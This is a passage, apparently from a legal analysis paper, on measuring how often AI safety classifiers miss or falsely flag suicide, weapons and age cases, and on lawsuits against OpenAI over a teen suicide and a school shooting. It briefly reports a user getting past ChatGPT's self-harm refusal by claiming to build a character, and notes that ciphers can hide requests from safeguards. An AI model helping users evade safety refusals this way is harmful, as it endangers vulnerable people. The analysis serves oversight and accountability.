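The model did almost perfectly on single messages and much worse over long conversations. The two tests use different grading, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that testing a classifier only on isolated messages may overstate how well it works. A person's intentions may become clear only over many turns, and a classifier with excellent recall on single sentences may still miss them.

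These results also affect the threshold, because the harm from a miss depends on what the chatbot does next. If the model handles a conversation well, a user whom the classifier missed may still hear about a helpline. In the long self-harm tests, the bare model responded badly in 31% of conversations, compared with 10% on Claude.ai. If misses do harm only when the model responds badly, a miss would do about three times as much harm on average with the bare model, so a company that uses it should set a lower threshold for its crisis notice. A company that builds a companion chatbot on someone else's model therefore should not copy the developer's threshold unless it also copies the developer's other safeguards.

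A direct test of a suicide classifier would need to count explicit and passive statements separately, because the pilot studies that Hanson describes had inconsistent results on passive ones. The mix of the two could otherwise distort the overall recall figure. Suppose that a classifier catches 95% of explicit statements and 50% of passive ones. At the same threshold, its recall would be 86% on a test set in which 80% of the statements are explicit, but about 64% on a service where only 30% are.

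Test writers may produce too many explicit statements, because these are easy to write and label. Passive statements are harder to label, and two clinicians may disagree about the same sentence. A developer could report recall for each type and how often the labellers agreed. The developer would also need harmless examples that resemble these statements, such as song lyrics, philosophical questions about death and jokes about dying of boredom.

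### Whether the operating points amount to a custom

Industry custom is some evidence of reasonable care, so a company would want to know whether developers have settled on a usual error rate. The table compares the clearest of the results above.

| Harm and system | Detection | Harmless cases flagged | Basis for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, 2025 classifiers | 95% of 5,681 artificial attacks, including Claude's own refusals | 0.38% of live conversations; 26.05% of graduate-level chemistry questions | Three limits on false alarms |
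| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cascade with probe | One serious jailbreak in 198,000 attack queries | At most 0.05% of live traffic | Earlier designs limited flags to 0.1% of WildChat |
| Nuclear weapons, classifier built with the NNSA | 94.8% of artificial harmful prompts | None of the artificial harmless prompts | A general aim of balance |
| Several harms, Fable 5 at launch | No single rate | Fewer than 5% of sessions, including correct flags | Catastrophic cost of misuse, and a faster release |
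| Cyberattacks, Fable 5.1 | Essentially all examples in Anthropic's test | Fewer than Fable 5, more than Opus 5 | Wider margin for a more capable model |

All five systems belong to one company, so even close agreement among them would not establish an industry custom. The share of live traffic they flag varies by up to a hundredfold. Some of this variation is reasonable, because switching to another model does less harm than refusing to answer, and a more capable model makes each miss more dangerous. If the weight given to misses relative to false alarms should depend on the response to a flag and the harm from a miss, a single usual error rate for all classifiers would suggest that companies were considering neither.

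Part of the variation also comes from differences in units. The 0.05% for the cascade is a share of exchanges or queries, while the 5% for Fable 5 is a share of sessions, which may contain many exchanges. If a session had 20 exchanges and false alarms were independent, a rate of 0.05% per exchange would affect about 1% of sessions, and the gap would shrink from hundredfold to fivefold.

Definitions of a false alarm also differ. The chemical-weapons classifiers have instructions to flag any conversation that teaches the model a cipher, whatever the message says, because ciphers can hide a request from the safeguards. Blocking a child's secret-code game is therefore correct by the paper's definition, although the child would see it as a mistake. Another developer might count the same block as a false alarm and report a higher false-alarm rate for identical behaviour.

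Developers agree more about method than about error rates. Both papers on Constitutional Classifiers first limit how much ordinary traffic the system may refuse, then look for the best detection within that limit. Two-stage designs have also spread beyond Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a fast first classifier to identify conversations about biology and a second that uses more compute to examine them. Anthropic planned to share its approach to nuclear risks with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in the hope that other developers would copy it. A plaintiff could reasonably point to a second-stage check as a precaution that leading developers already take.

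Limiting false alarms first is a poor model for a suicide classifier that only shows a crisis notice, because a limit that suits refusals is too strict for such a mild response. A company that copied the 0.1% limit could flag at most 1,000 of the example service's million conversations. Even if every flag were correct, it would miss at least half of the 2,000 conversations in which users express suicidal thoughts.

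The recall figures from tests of weapons classifiers do not apply to suicide classifiers either. Those tests measure how well a classifier resists people who are trying to deceive it and will keep trying until something works. Most people who mention suicide to a chatbot are probably not disguising what they mean, though they may express it vaguely or in slang. A classifier that is excellent at detecting disguised requests could still often miss vague remarks about not wanting to wake up. To compare two companies' suicide classifiers, an expert witness would have to run both on the same conversations, with the same definition of suicidal thoughts and at the thresholds the companies actually used.

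## Measuring error rates in live traffic

On a running service, unlike in a controlled test, someone has to read a conversation to find out whether the classifier judged it correctly. Companies normally read only the conversations it flags, so they find its false alarms but not its misses. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. The English bowel-cancer pilot had the same problem because nobody with a reading below 20 had a colonoscopy.

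OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. An adult user can name a friend or relative for OpenAI to notify in a crisis. When automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, a small trained team reviews the case and decides whether to notify that person. The review removes false alarms, but it cannot help a user the monitoring missed, because the team never sees that user's conversation.

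A company that calculated recall from reviewed cases alone would always get 100%. Adding the misses it happened to learn about would barely correct the estimate. If users reported 20 of setting A's 400 weekly misses, recall would appear to be 1,600 out of 1,620, or about 99%, when it is really 80%.

A company may also fail to look for a harm at all. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI did not see how widespread disturbing conversations had become. Its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress.

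### Sampling the unflagged conversations

The direct remedy is to read a random sample of the conversations the classifier did not flag. At setting A, there are 988,420 of these a week, of which 400 are misses, so a sample of 10,000 will contain about four. If reviewers find exactly four, scaling up gives an estimate of 395 misses a week. That is close to the truth, but chance could easily have produced a count of two or eight instead. The exact 95% confidence interval for the count is 1.09 to 10.24, or between 108 and 1,012 misses a week. Recall, which is 1,600 / (1,600 + misses), could therefore be anywhere from about 61% to 94%.

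At five minutes a conversation, reading this sample takes 833 hours, nearly as long as reviewing all of a week's flags. A sample ten times larger, with 40 misses, would narrow the range for recall to between 75% and 85%, but reading it would take more than 8,000 hours.

The company can get more from the same amount of reading by dividing the unflagged conversations by score and reading a larger share of those just below the threshold, where misses are more common. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. Ofcom proposed a version of it for building test sets, partly because it lets the tester include extra near-neighbours of illegal content. In the example, the lower threshold of setting B provides a natural dividing line:

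| Unflagged conversations | Number | Read | Misses found | Each miss stands for | Estimated misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Between the thresholds of A and B | 40,220 | 2,000 | 15 | about 20 | about 300 |
| Below the threshold of B | 948,200 | 8,000 | 1 | about 119 | about 120 |

Applying the weights in the fifth column gives an estimate of about 420 misses a week. Ignoring them would turn 16 misses in 10,000 conversations into an estimate of nearly 1,600 misses a week and a recall of only 50%. The weighted design is roughly as precise as a simple random sample of 22,000 conversations. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lower band, where one miss more or less changes the estimate by 119.

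A company that only wants to choose between A and B can ignore the lower band, because neither setting flags anything there. Finding 15 misses among the 2,000 implies that B would detect between 169 and 497 more people a week, with between 80 and 237 extra false alarms for each. If the company thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, it should stay at A, and if it thinks 300 times, it should move to B. If it thinks 133 times, which is within the estimated range, it needs to read a larger sample to decide.

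Reading conversations that score near the threshold finds only the misses that the classifier almost caught. A passive remark that resembles philosophy may score close to zero. To find such cases, the company needs another way to choose what to read, such as a different model. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes AI judges that check millions of conversations, in multiple languages, for faults in its models' behaviour, including some that users apparently did not notice. A similar judge could search unflagged conversations for people in danger and pass a few to human readers. However, it might miss the same conversations as the classifier, so the company would still need a random sample to check the judge.

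Even a careful reviewer can't detect some misses from a single conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request may look harmless until someone connects it with signs of distress in an earlier conversation. A reviewer who saw only the later conversation would also label it harmless. To count these misses, reviewers would have to sample users instead of conversations and read more of what each user wrote. OpenAI's models now write short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which could give a reviewer the context without the full history. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factuality in OpenAI's tests, so some would mislead the reviewer.

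### Testing with known cases

A company can also collect harmful conversations by some route that does not depend on the classifier, then count how many the classifier flags. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the rule of three: after n cases without a miss, the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/n. To support a claim of at least 95% recall, it needs 59 harmful conversations with no misses, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. If the classifier misses one, the company needs 93. A claim of at least 99% recall requires 299 with no misses.

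A classifier with a true recall of 97% would get through all 59 cases without a miss only about 17% of the time, so failing the test does not prove that recall is below 95%. The cases must also be typical of real traffic. Cases from the flagged queue are unsuitable because the classifier has already caught them. At a base rate of 0.2%, reviewers would need to read about 29,500 randomly chosen conversations to find 59 cases.

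Testers can avoid most of that reading by seeding, which means posing as users in danger on the live service and seeing how it responds. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT's alerts to parents this way. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and talked about cutting herself for 15 minutes. During a 30-minute test, another tester wrote of needing a plan "to end it". Neither conversation produced an alert, nor did conversations lasting an hour.

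Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports no alerts on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents. If 13 accounts were independent and every conversation warranted an alert, the true alert rate for such accounts would probably be below 21%. The only alerts came on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so the institute suspects that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on the severity of what a teenager writes. If so, tests on new accounts understate recall for established users, but they also show a serious weakness for teenagers who first use ChatGPT in a crisis.

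Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) adds that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. The result can't be read as a recall of 2 in 450, because an alert concerns a teenager's situation rather than a single prompt, and OpenAI promises alerts only in "limited high-risk situations". A seeded test also measures the whole system, so a missing alert could be due to the classifier, a human reviewer or a faulty link between accounts. A missing alert affects parents the same way whatever the cause, but a developer needs to know the cause before deciding whether to lower the threshold.

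Reports from users, families and crisis services provide real cases at little cost. If a company learns of 50 suicidal users this way and its classifier had flagged 40 of them, its estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 66% to 90%. This estimate is unbiased only if the reported cases were as easy to detect as the others. They may not be, because families usually learn of a case after something terrible has happened, and users who stayed safe may never mention what they wrote. Later deaths and hospital admissions are an even worse substitute for labels, since most people who express suicidal thoughts do not go on to attempt suicide.

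### When experts disagree about the label

All these methods assume that a reader can tell a miss from a correct decision, but trained people often disagree about conversations involving serious mental health situations. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses in such conversations and reported that they agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. They were judging whether the chatbot's response was desirable, not whether the user was at risk, so the figure cannot serve as the error rate of a suicide label.

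Raw agreement can also flatter the labellers. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two clinicians each call half of the cases undesirable, they would agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 74%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two labellers who marked every unflagged conversation harmless would agree 100% of the time without finding any harm. A company should therefore measure agreement on a set with many borderline remarks.

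When harm is rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can badly distort an estimate of recall. If a labeller wrongly marks one in 1,000 harmless conversations as suicidal, the sample of 10,000 will contain about ten false misses along with the four real ones, and estimated recall will fall from 80% to 54%. To correct this, two more experts can read the 14 conversations marked as misses, which takes a few hours. If they still disagree about some, the company can calculate recall twice, once counting those conversations as harmful and once as harmless.

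### OpenAI's prevalence estimates

The best-known figures from live traffic are OpenAI's October 2025 estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so the percentages cannot be added. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026. If the suicide-related rate still held, that would mean about 1.35 million people a week. Neither that update nor OpenAI's May post on context gave a new prevalence estimate.

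OpenAI cautions that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly. Setting A shows how large the effect can be. Epidemiologists often estimate the base rate from the share of cases a test flags:

base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Setting A flags 1.158% of conversations. Using the true false-positive rate of 1%, the company would correctly estimate a base rate of 0.2%. If it believed the false-positive rate was 1.1%, it would estimate 0.07%, and if it believed the rate was 0.9%, it would estimate 0.33%. The higher of these two estimates is more than four times the lower, although each comes from an error of only 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate.

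In a footnote to its post, OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off between precision and recall and says that useful recall requires tolerating some false positives, but it gives no figure for either measure. It reports that the updated GPT‑5 complied with company policies in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult self-harm conversations, but it chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them, and it says the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI also estimates that faulty responses fell by 65% in live traffic. If it finds the relevant conversations with a classifier, however, that estimate leaves out users whom the classifier misses, and ChatGPT may respond worst to the remarks that are hardest to recognise.

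### Age prediction

ChatGPT also tries to detect users under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals, including the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and the times of day it is active. Accounts the model classes as under 18 get extra restrictions on content such as violent or romantic role play. When OpenAI is not confident about a user's age, it applies the restrictions by default.

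This default is a choice of threshold. If OpenAI restricted every account with at least a 20% chance of belonging to a minor, it would be treating a missed minor as four times as bad as a restricted adult. OpenAI has not said what level of confidence it requires. The restrictions are mild, but being classified as a minor may have other consequences. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, whereas *Building towards age prediction* said the company's response to under-18s could involve law enforcement in rare cases of acute distress.

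An adult whom the model has wrongly classed as a minor can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie or government ID. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and that OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once Persona has verified it. Users already classed as adults don't see the option to verify. Data from appeals therefore has almost pure verification bias. It includes adults treated as minors but not minors treated as adults, who have little reason to complain.

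Appeals undercount false alarms too. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults placed in teen mode saw the correction process as an invasion of privacy. Suppose the model restricts 880,000 minors and 450,000 adults, and 30% of the adults appeal successfully. A company that counted only successful appeals would estimate that 10% of its restrictions were mistakes, when the true share is 34%.

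OpenAI describes age prediction as "not perfect" and has published no error rates. The only public figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites the report's finding that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. If that means 12% of minors, recall was 88%, and 120,000 of every million minors would get the adult version. Without the rate at which the system classified adults as minors, nobody can tell whether 12% reflects a weak model or a high threshold. OpenAI's plan to let adults generate erotic content, which it later delayed, would have made each miss more harmful, so a previously reasonable threshold might no longer have been reasonable.

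OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) repeated in August that the system automatically places users in teen mode if it estimates that they are under 18. But the institute's test accounts registered to adults never switched, even after many days and after testers told ChatGPT they were 13. This is hard to reconcile with a cautious default, unless OpenAI treats an adult birth date as strong evidence. The result is compatible with the complaints from adults, because a poor classifier can make both kinds of error often. OpenAI could measure how often the model misses teenagers by running it on accounts that parents have linked, with the stated age hidden, though teenagers with linked accounts may behave differently from those who lie about their age.

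### When a measurement goes out of date

An error rate describes one model, one threshold and one period of traffic. The material on a service changes over time, which is known as domain shift or drift, so Ofcom expects to update any test datasets it builds. A popular television drama about suicide, for example, can raise the false-positive rate. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones as its categories and methods develop.

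A change in the mix of users can change overall recall even if each group behaves as before. Suppose a classifier has 85% recall in English and 55% in other languages, and one in six harmful conversations is not in English. Overall recall is 80%. If the company expands abroad and the non-English share of harmful conversations rises to half, recall falls to 70%. Launching a version for teenagers could have a similar effect, since they may express distress differently from adults. To support a claim of 95% recall separately in ten languages, the company would need at least 590 known positives, 59 in each.

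Monitoring the total number of flags will not reliably reveal such changes. If setting A's recall fell from 80% to 60%, the classifier would flag 400 fewer harmful conversations a week, but a simultaneous rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.04% would add about 400 false alarms and leave the total about the same.

Updates to the chatbot can matter as much as updates to the classifier. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same prompts on ChatGPT before and after the launch of teen mode and reported that some protections got worse. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the institute thought it should have made. When the chatbot's own protections get worse, each classifier miss does more harm, so the best threshold is lower even if the classifier's error rates have not changed.

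A company should therefore measure again when it changes either model, the definition of harm or the response to a flag, and when it starts serving a new country or age group. It should also do so after an unexplained shift in the distribution of scores or several reports of similar misses. Rerunning a fixed set of labelled conversations shows whether an update has damaged the classifier, but detecting a change in users requires fresh traffic. A calendar deadline, such as the six-month review in Ofcom's code, catches slow drift that these triggers miss.

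### The privacy cost of looking for misses

To measure how many harmful conversations a classifier misses, a company has to read the private conversations of people it has no reason to suspect. At setting A, a reviewer reads about six harmless conversations for each harmful one among those flagged, and about 2,500 in a random sample of those not flagged. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a small team that could not keep up with millions of ChatGPT messages, and a former reviewer who felt she was reading people's diaries for a living.

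The people in the sample gain little from having their conversations read, and the labels create a new list of sensitive facts that could leak. Users who know that strangers may read any conversation might also stop confiding in the chatbot, which would lower the recall that the company is trying to measure. These are strong reasons to keep samples small, but not to avoid sampling. Without sampling, a company could keep missing most distressed users who speak a particular language and never find out.

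Removing identifying details from conversations can make them harder to label correctly, because the meaning of a remark about not being around next month may depend on details of the user's life. Hanson describes the same dilemma for developers using training data covered by HIPAA, the main US health privacy law. Stripping out the law's 18 kinds of identifier often removes context that a model needs, while keeping the context makes the person easier to recognise. Hanson suggests that policymakers clarify safe harbours for companies trying to protect both safety and privacy.

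Anonymity can also prevent the company from helping a user in crisis. If a reviewer finds a suicidal user in the sample, New York's law arguably requires a crisis notice "upon detection", but nobody can send one if the company has destroyed the link to the account. The company could instead keep the link in a separate system that lets the reviewer trigger the notice without learning who the user is. The Trusted Contact feature limits disclosure in a similar way, since its notifications give the general reason for concern but leave out what the user wrote.

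The company can reduce the number of conversations people read by sampling only those relevant to the decision. Choosing between A and B required reading 2,000 conversations from the band between them, a fifth as many as the 10,000 in the random sample. An automated judge could narrow the selection further, but automatically analysing every conversation for signs of mental illness is also intrusive, even if no person reads the results.

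## Lawsuits in which classifier flags became evidence

After a death, lawyers may read every message a user sent, including those the company's reviewers never saw, and learn how its classifier scored them. Such flags and scores appear in two groups of lawsuits against OpenAI, one mostly over suicides and the other over a school shooting in Canada. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether OpenAI responded to the flags reasonably, and many of the facts are still allegations.

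### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, yet OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

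If these figures are right, a lower threshold would have made little difference. The other 196 flagged messages scored 50% or less, so the software was already flagging messages below the usual default. Even a threshold of 90% would have given OpenAI 23 occasions to act. The parents' strongest complaint is about what happened after a message was flagged. They point out that ChatGPT automatically refuses requests for copyrighted text, which suggests that OpenAI could also have stopped conversations about suicide. But this doesn't show that stopping them would have been wise, because breaking off a conversation with someone in crisis may do harm in a way that refusing to print song lyrics almost never does.

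The last photograph Adam uploaded showed his preparations for suicide, but his parents allege that it scored 0% for self-harm, which no useful threshold could have caught. A person who had read his earlier messages would have understood the photograph, so the fault lay in scoring each item separately. The parents similarly criticize OpenAI's tests of the chatbot, citing figures that show GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on single prompts about self-harm instructions but 73.5% in longer conversations.

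The parents attribute the 0% score to OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can also use. If their lawyers ran the conversations through it after Adam's death, the results may differ from what the live system recorded at the time. The parents also quote OpenAI's claim that the tool detects self-harm with up to 99.8% accuracy, but a classifier that never flagged anything would be just as accurate on the example service.

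OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. According to Particle News' *OpenAI disputes liability in teen suicide case*, the company denied that ChatGPT caused the death and cited more than 100 occasions when the chatbot directed Adam to crisis help. It also blamed misuse of ChatGPT, as well as risk factors that predated his use of it, and invoked Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide. Adam's parents call some of the referrals perfunctory. They allege that he got past one refusal by saying he was building a character, after ChatGPT had suggested a creative purpose.

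ChatGPT's 100 referrals to crisis help strengthen OpenAI's position on causation, because Adam's parents must explain why some further step would probably have saved him when the referrals did not. But the referrals also weaken any claim that OpenAI's systems failed to recognise the danger, because ChatGPT could hardly have offered crisis help so often without detecting signs of a crisis. One more referral would probably have done little, so stronger precautions, such as human review or a message to his parents, are more worth arguing about. OpenAI has since introduced parental controls.

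*Raine* has not reached trial. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge agreed in February to coordinate 12 suits. The Superior Court of California's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. By December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 suits before him, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

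The families argue that ChatGPT is a product, while OpenAI argues that it is a service. This dispute is central to the suits and could decide who has to justify the threshold. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused an injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If a court treated the threshold and the response to a flag as part of ChatGPT's design, OpenAI would have to defend them. In an ordinary negligence claim, the parents would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

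### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, a former ChatGPT user killed eight people at her home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her account eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Staff debated whether to alert the police and decided against it. OpenAI closed the account, but she opened another, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

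After the shooting, OpenAI said the account had not met its criterion for a police referral, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Within weeks, it told the Canadian government that it had made the criterion more flexible, so that a user need not have discussed a target, a method and a time, and that it would have referred the account under the new rule. The criterion works as a threshold, although people apply it without a score, and the change lowered it.

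Plaintiffs may not be able to use a company's later change to a classifier to prove negligence. The US Federal Rules of Evidence generally bar evidence of later safety improvements when it is offered to show fault, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make improvements. Courts can admit the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it.

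OpenAI had a tiered response, as decision theory supports, with a lower threshold for closing an account than for calling the police. But closing the account also made the user harder to monitor, because her new account was not linked to her history. A company considering a ban should count this loss of information as a drawback. If it bans a user over possible violence, it needs some way to recognise that person's next account, which may require collecting more data about everyone.

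Thirty new plaintiffs brought the number of claims against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia sued on 21 September. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports the province's allegation that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police. Other plaintiffs allege that executives put the company's reputation ahead of safety. In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), OpenAI executive Jason Kwon denies that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, had a role in the decision. If the province proves its allegation, then the classifier worked, at least some of the reviewers acted correctly, and the dispute is about the managers who overruled them.

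OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). On 7 December it asked the federal courts to dismiss them, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. It said it lacks the special duty of a psychotherapist "whose patient makes a serious threat against a readily identifiable person" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*). That condition resembles the limit California's legislature placed on *Tarasoff* in 1985.

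The argument has some force. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge threats, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users it has never met. Even a therapist might have no duty to warn if a patient described gun violence without naming a victim. But a duty that depends on a named victim works better for private quarrels than for mass shootings, in which the killer may have no particular person in mind. OpenAI's revised criterion no longer requires a user to name a target.

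OpenAI says ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of the shooter's prompts and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The company denies that updates in late 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content, and says her use fell by more than 90% after she complained about the updates. Like the referrals in Adam Raine's case, the refusals are evidence both that OpenAI took care and that it had warning. A rule that counted refusals per user might have prompted another review, though it would also flag people who write violent fiction. If many of the refusals came after the ban, such a rule might also have drawn attention to the second account.

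### A father whom Google reported to the authorities

The best-known false alarm in child abuse detection never led to a lawsuit. The New York Times reported in August 2022 that a San Francisco father, whom it called Mark, had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals in February 2021 because a nurse asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied them to his Google account, and Google's software flagged them as possible child abuse. Human reviewers did not recognise them as medical. Google closed the account and reported Mark to the national clearinghouse for such reports, which passes them to the police.

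The police obtained a warrant for Mark's data, including his searches and location history, and concluded that no crime had occurred. Google still refused to restore the account. Mark lost years of family photographs, his email and his phone number, so the detective could not reach him by phone or email.

Human review failed here because neither the reviewers nor the classifier had information about the nurse's request. The earlier example of reviewers who reject 95% of false alarms is therefore too optimistic for cases where the decisive fact is outside the flagged material. Google could have asked Mark for an explanation before acting, but asking every suspect would give real abusers time to destroy evidence. After the police cleared him, though, Google had much less reason to keep his account closed.

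Federal law requires American companies to report apparent child abuse material when they find it, but does not require them to search for it. Closing the account was Google's own decision. A company that must report at a low threshold can still require stronger evidence before it permanently deletes someone's account.

Mark considered suing but decided it was not worth the $7,000 it might cost. Families suing over a death have far larger claims and often find lawyers willing to work for a share of the damages. Court records will therefore contain many more alleged misses than false alarms, even if false alarms are much more common.

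### What a flag proves about knowledge

A flag can help prove that a company knew of a danger, but it matters whether anyone read it. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, employees reviewed the conversations, and the law generally treats what employees learn at work as known to their employer. The Raines' allegations concern automatic scores, and it is less clear that a company knows about a score no employee has seen.

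Negligence also covers what a company should have known, so a classifier score that nobody read hurts the company's defense. Having already computed the score, the company can't easily argue that finding the danger would have cost too much. It has to explain why it didn't act on the score, or why it set the threshold for action higher. A good answer would describe what would have happened to everyone else with similar scores if the company had acted on them.

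OpenAI has a stronger defense when nobody had identified a threat. In a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also denies that it had a duty to warn. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, it has to rely more on the argument that it had no duty, because its staff had discussed the account.

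National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs will request internal safety evaluations and records of known risks. They could then obtain the classifier's scores along with the test results the company had when it chose the threshold. A memo showing that a lower threshold would have caught twice as many suicidal users with only a few more false alarms could be more damaging to the company than any single flag.

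Some of this evidence will become public. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal all of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations in the complaints and briefs. She allowed redactions only for instructions on making weapons and references to third parties. The complete logs remained subject to a further request. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in a separate California case, a judge ordered OpenAI in April to keep an alleged stalker's account locked until a further hearing in May. That order was easy to enforce because it covered one account and required one action. An order requiring "reasonable" thresholds for all users would lack that specificity, which is the problem that defeated the order against LabMD.

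Keeping no classifier scores would be a poor way for a company to protect itself in court. Detection laws require the company to look for danger, and without records it cannot measure how often its classifier misses it. Courts can also penalise a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit. If outsiders can run the same classifier, plaintiffs may be able to recreate the scores anyway, but the company would have lost the data on other users that might have justified its threshold.

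### Whether the score is Hand's probability

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts treat an AI system's predictive processing as a proxy for foresight and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. Courts would use both to trace responsibility back to the people who built and ran the system. A lawyer could extend this proposal by using a classifier's score as P, the probability of harm in the Hand formula.

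The two probabilities measure different things. Even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.9 means only a 90% chance that a message belongs in the self-harm category. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who send such messages will die without further help, and that a proposed response would prevent 2% of those deaths. The chance that responding to this message saves a life is then

0.9 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.000018

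or about one in 56,000. If the law values a death at $10 million, the response is worth up to $180. Using 0.9 itself as P would give $9 million, which is 50,000 times too much. But $180 is still more than enough to pay for a crisis notice and five minutes of a reviewer's time. It might not justify a police visit once the harm from mistaken visits is counted.

Treating the score as P would also weaken the Raines' case at the worst moment in their account. The final photograph allegedly scored 0%, so the formula would imply that OpenAI owed Adam no precaution when he sent it. That is wrong because P should be the probability of harm given everything the company could reasonably have considered, including the earlier messages, and one item's score leaves most of that out.

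A lawyer also can't treat the 181 higher-scoring messages as independent warnings, because classifiers tend to repeat their mistakes. A classifier that wrongly flags the first page of a novel will probably wrongly flag the next 180 too. In Adam's case, the content of the messages, which allegedly includes explicit statements that he intended to kill himself, is much stronger evidence than the number of flags.

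A court can still use scores to help estimate P if it compares them with outcomes. The company could identify other users with a similar pattern of scores and estimate how many came to serious harm. This is close to what Mukherjee and Chang want from foresight, since it concerns what the people running the system should have learned from its signals. The estimate would be uncertain because companies rarely learn what happens to users after they log off.

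### What one death reveals about the error rate

Lawyers search a user's history for warnings after someone has been harmed, but the reviewers who looked at the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025 did not know the outcome. Suppose a company closes 5,000 accounts a year over violent conversations, and one of those users later kills someone. The killer's file will look alarming afterwards, but some of the other 4,999 may look just as alarming. A fair test of the reviewers' decision would be to mix the Tumbler Ridge file with others from the same month and have new reviewers, who do not know the outcomes, decide which users they would report.

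Even a very good classifier will eventually miss someone who dies. Take the example service and assume that one in 10,000 missed conversations is followed by a death that leads to a lawsuit. At setting A, the classifier misses 20,800 conversations a year, and at setting B, which has a lower threshold, it misses 5,200. If the deaths are independent, the chance of at least one such lawsuit in a year is:

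| Conversations a week | Setting A (80% recall) | Setting B (95% recall) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 88% | 41% |
| 10 million | Over 99.9% | 99.4% |

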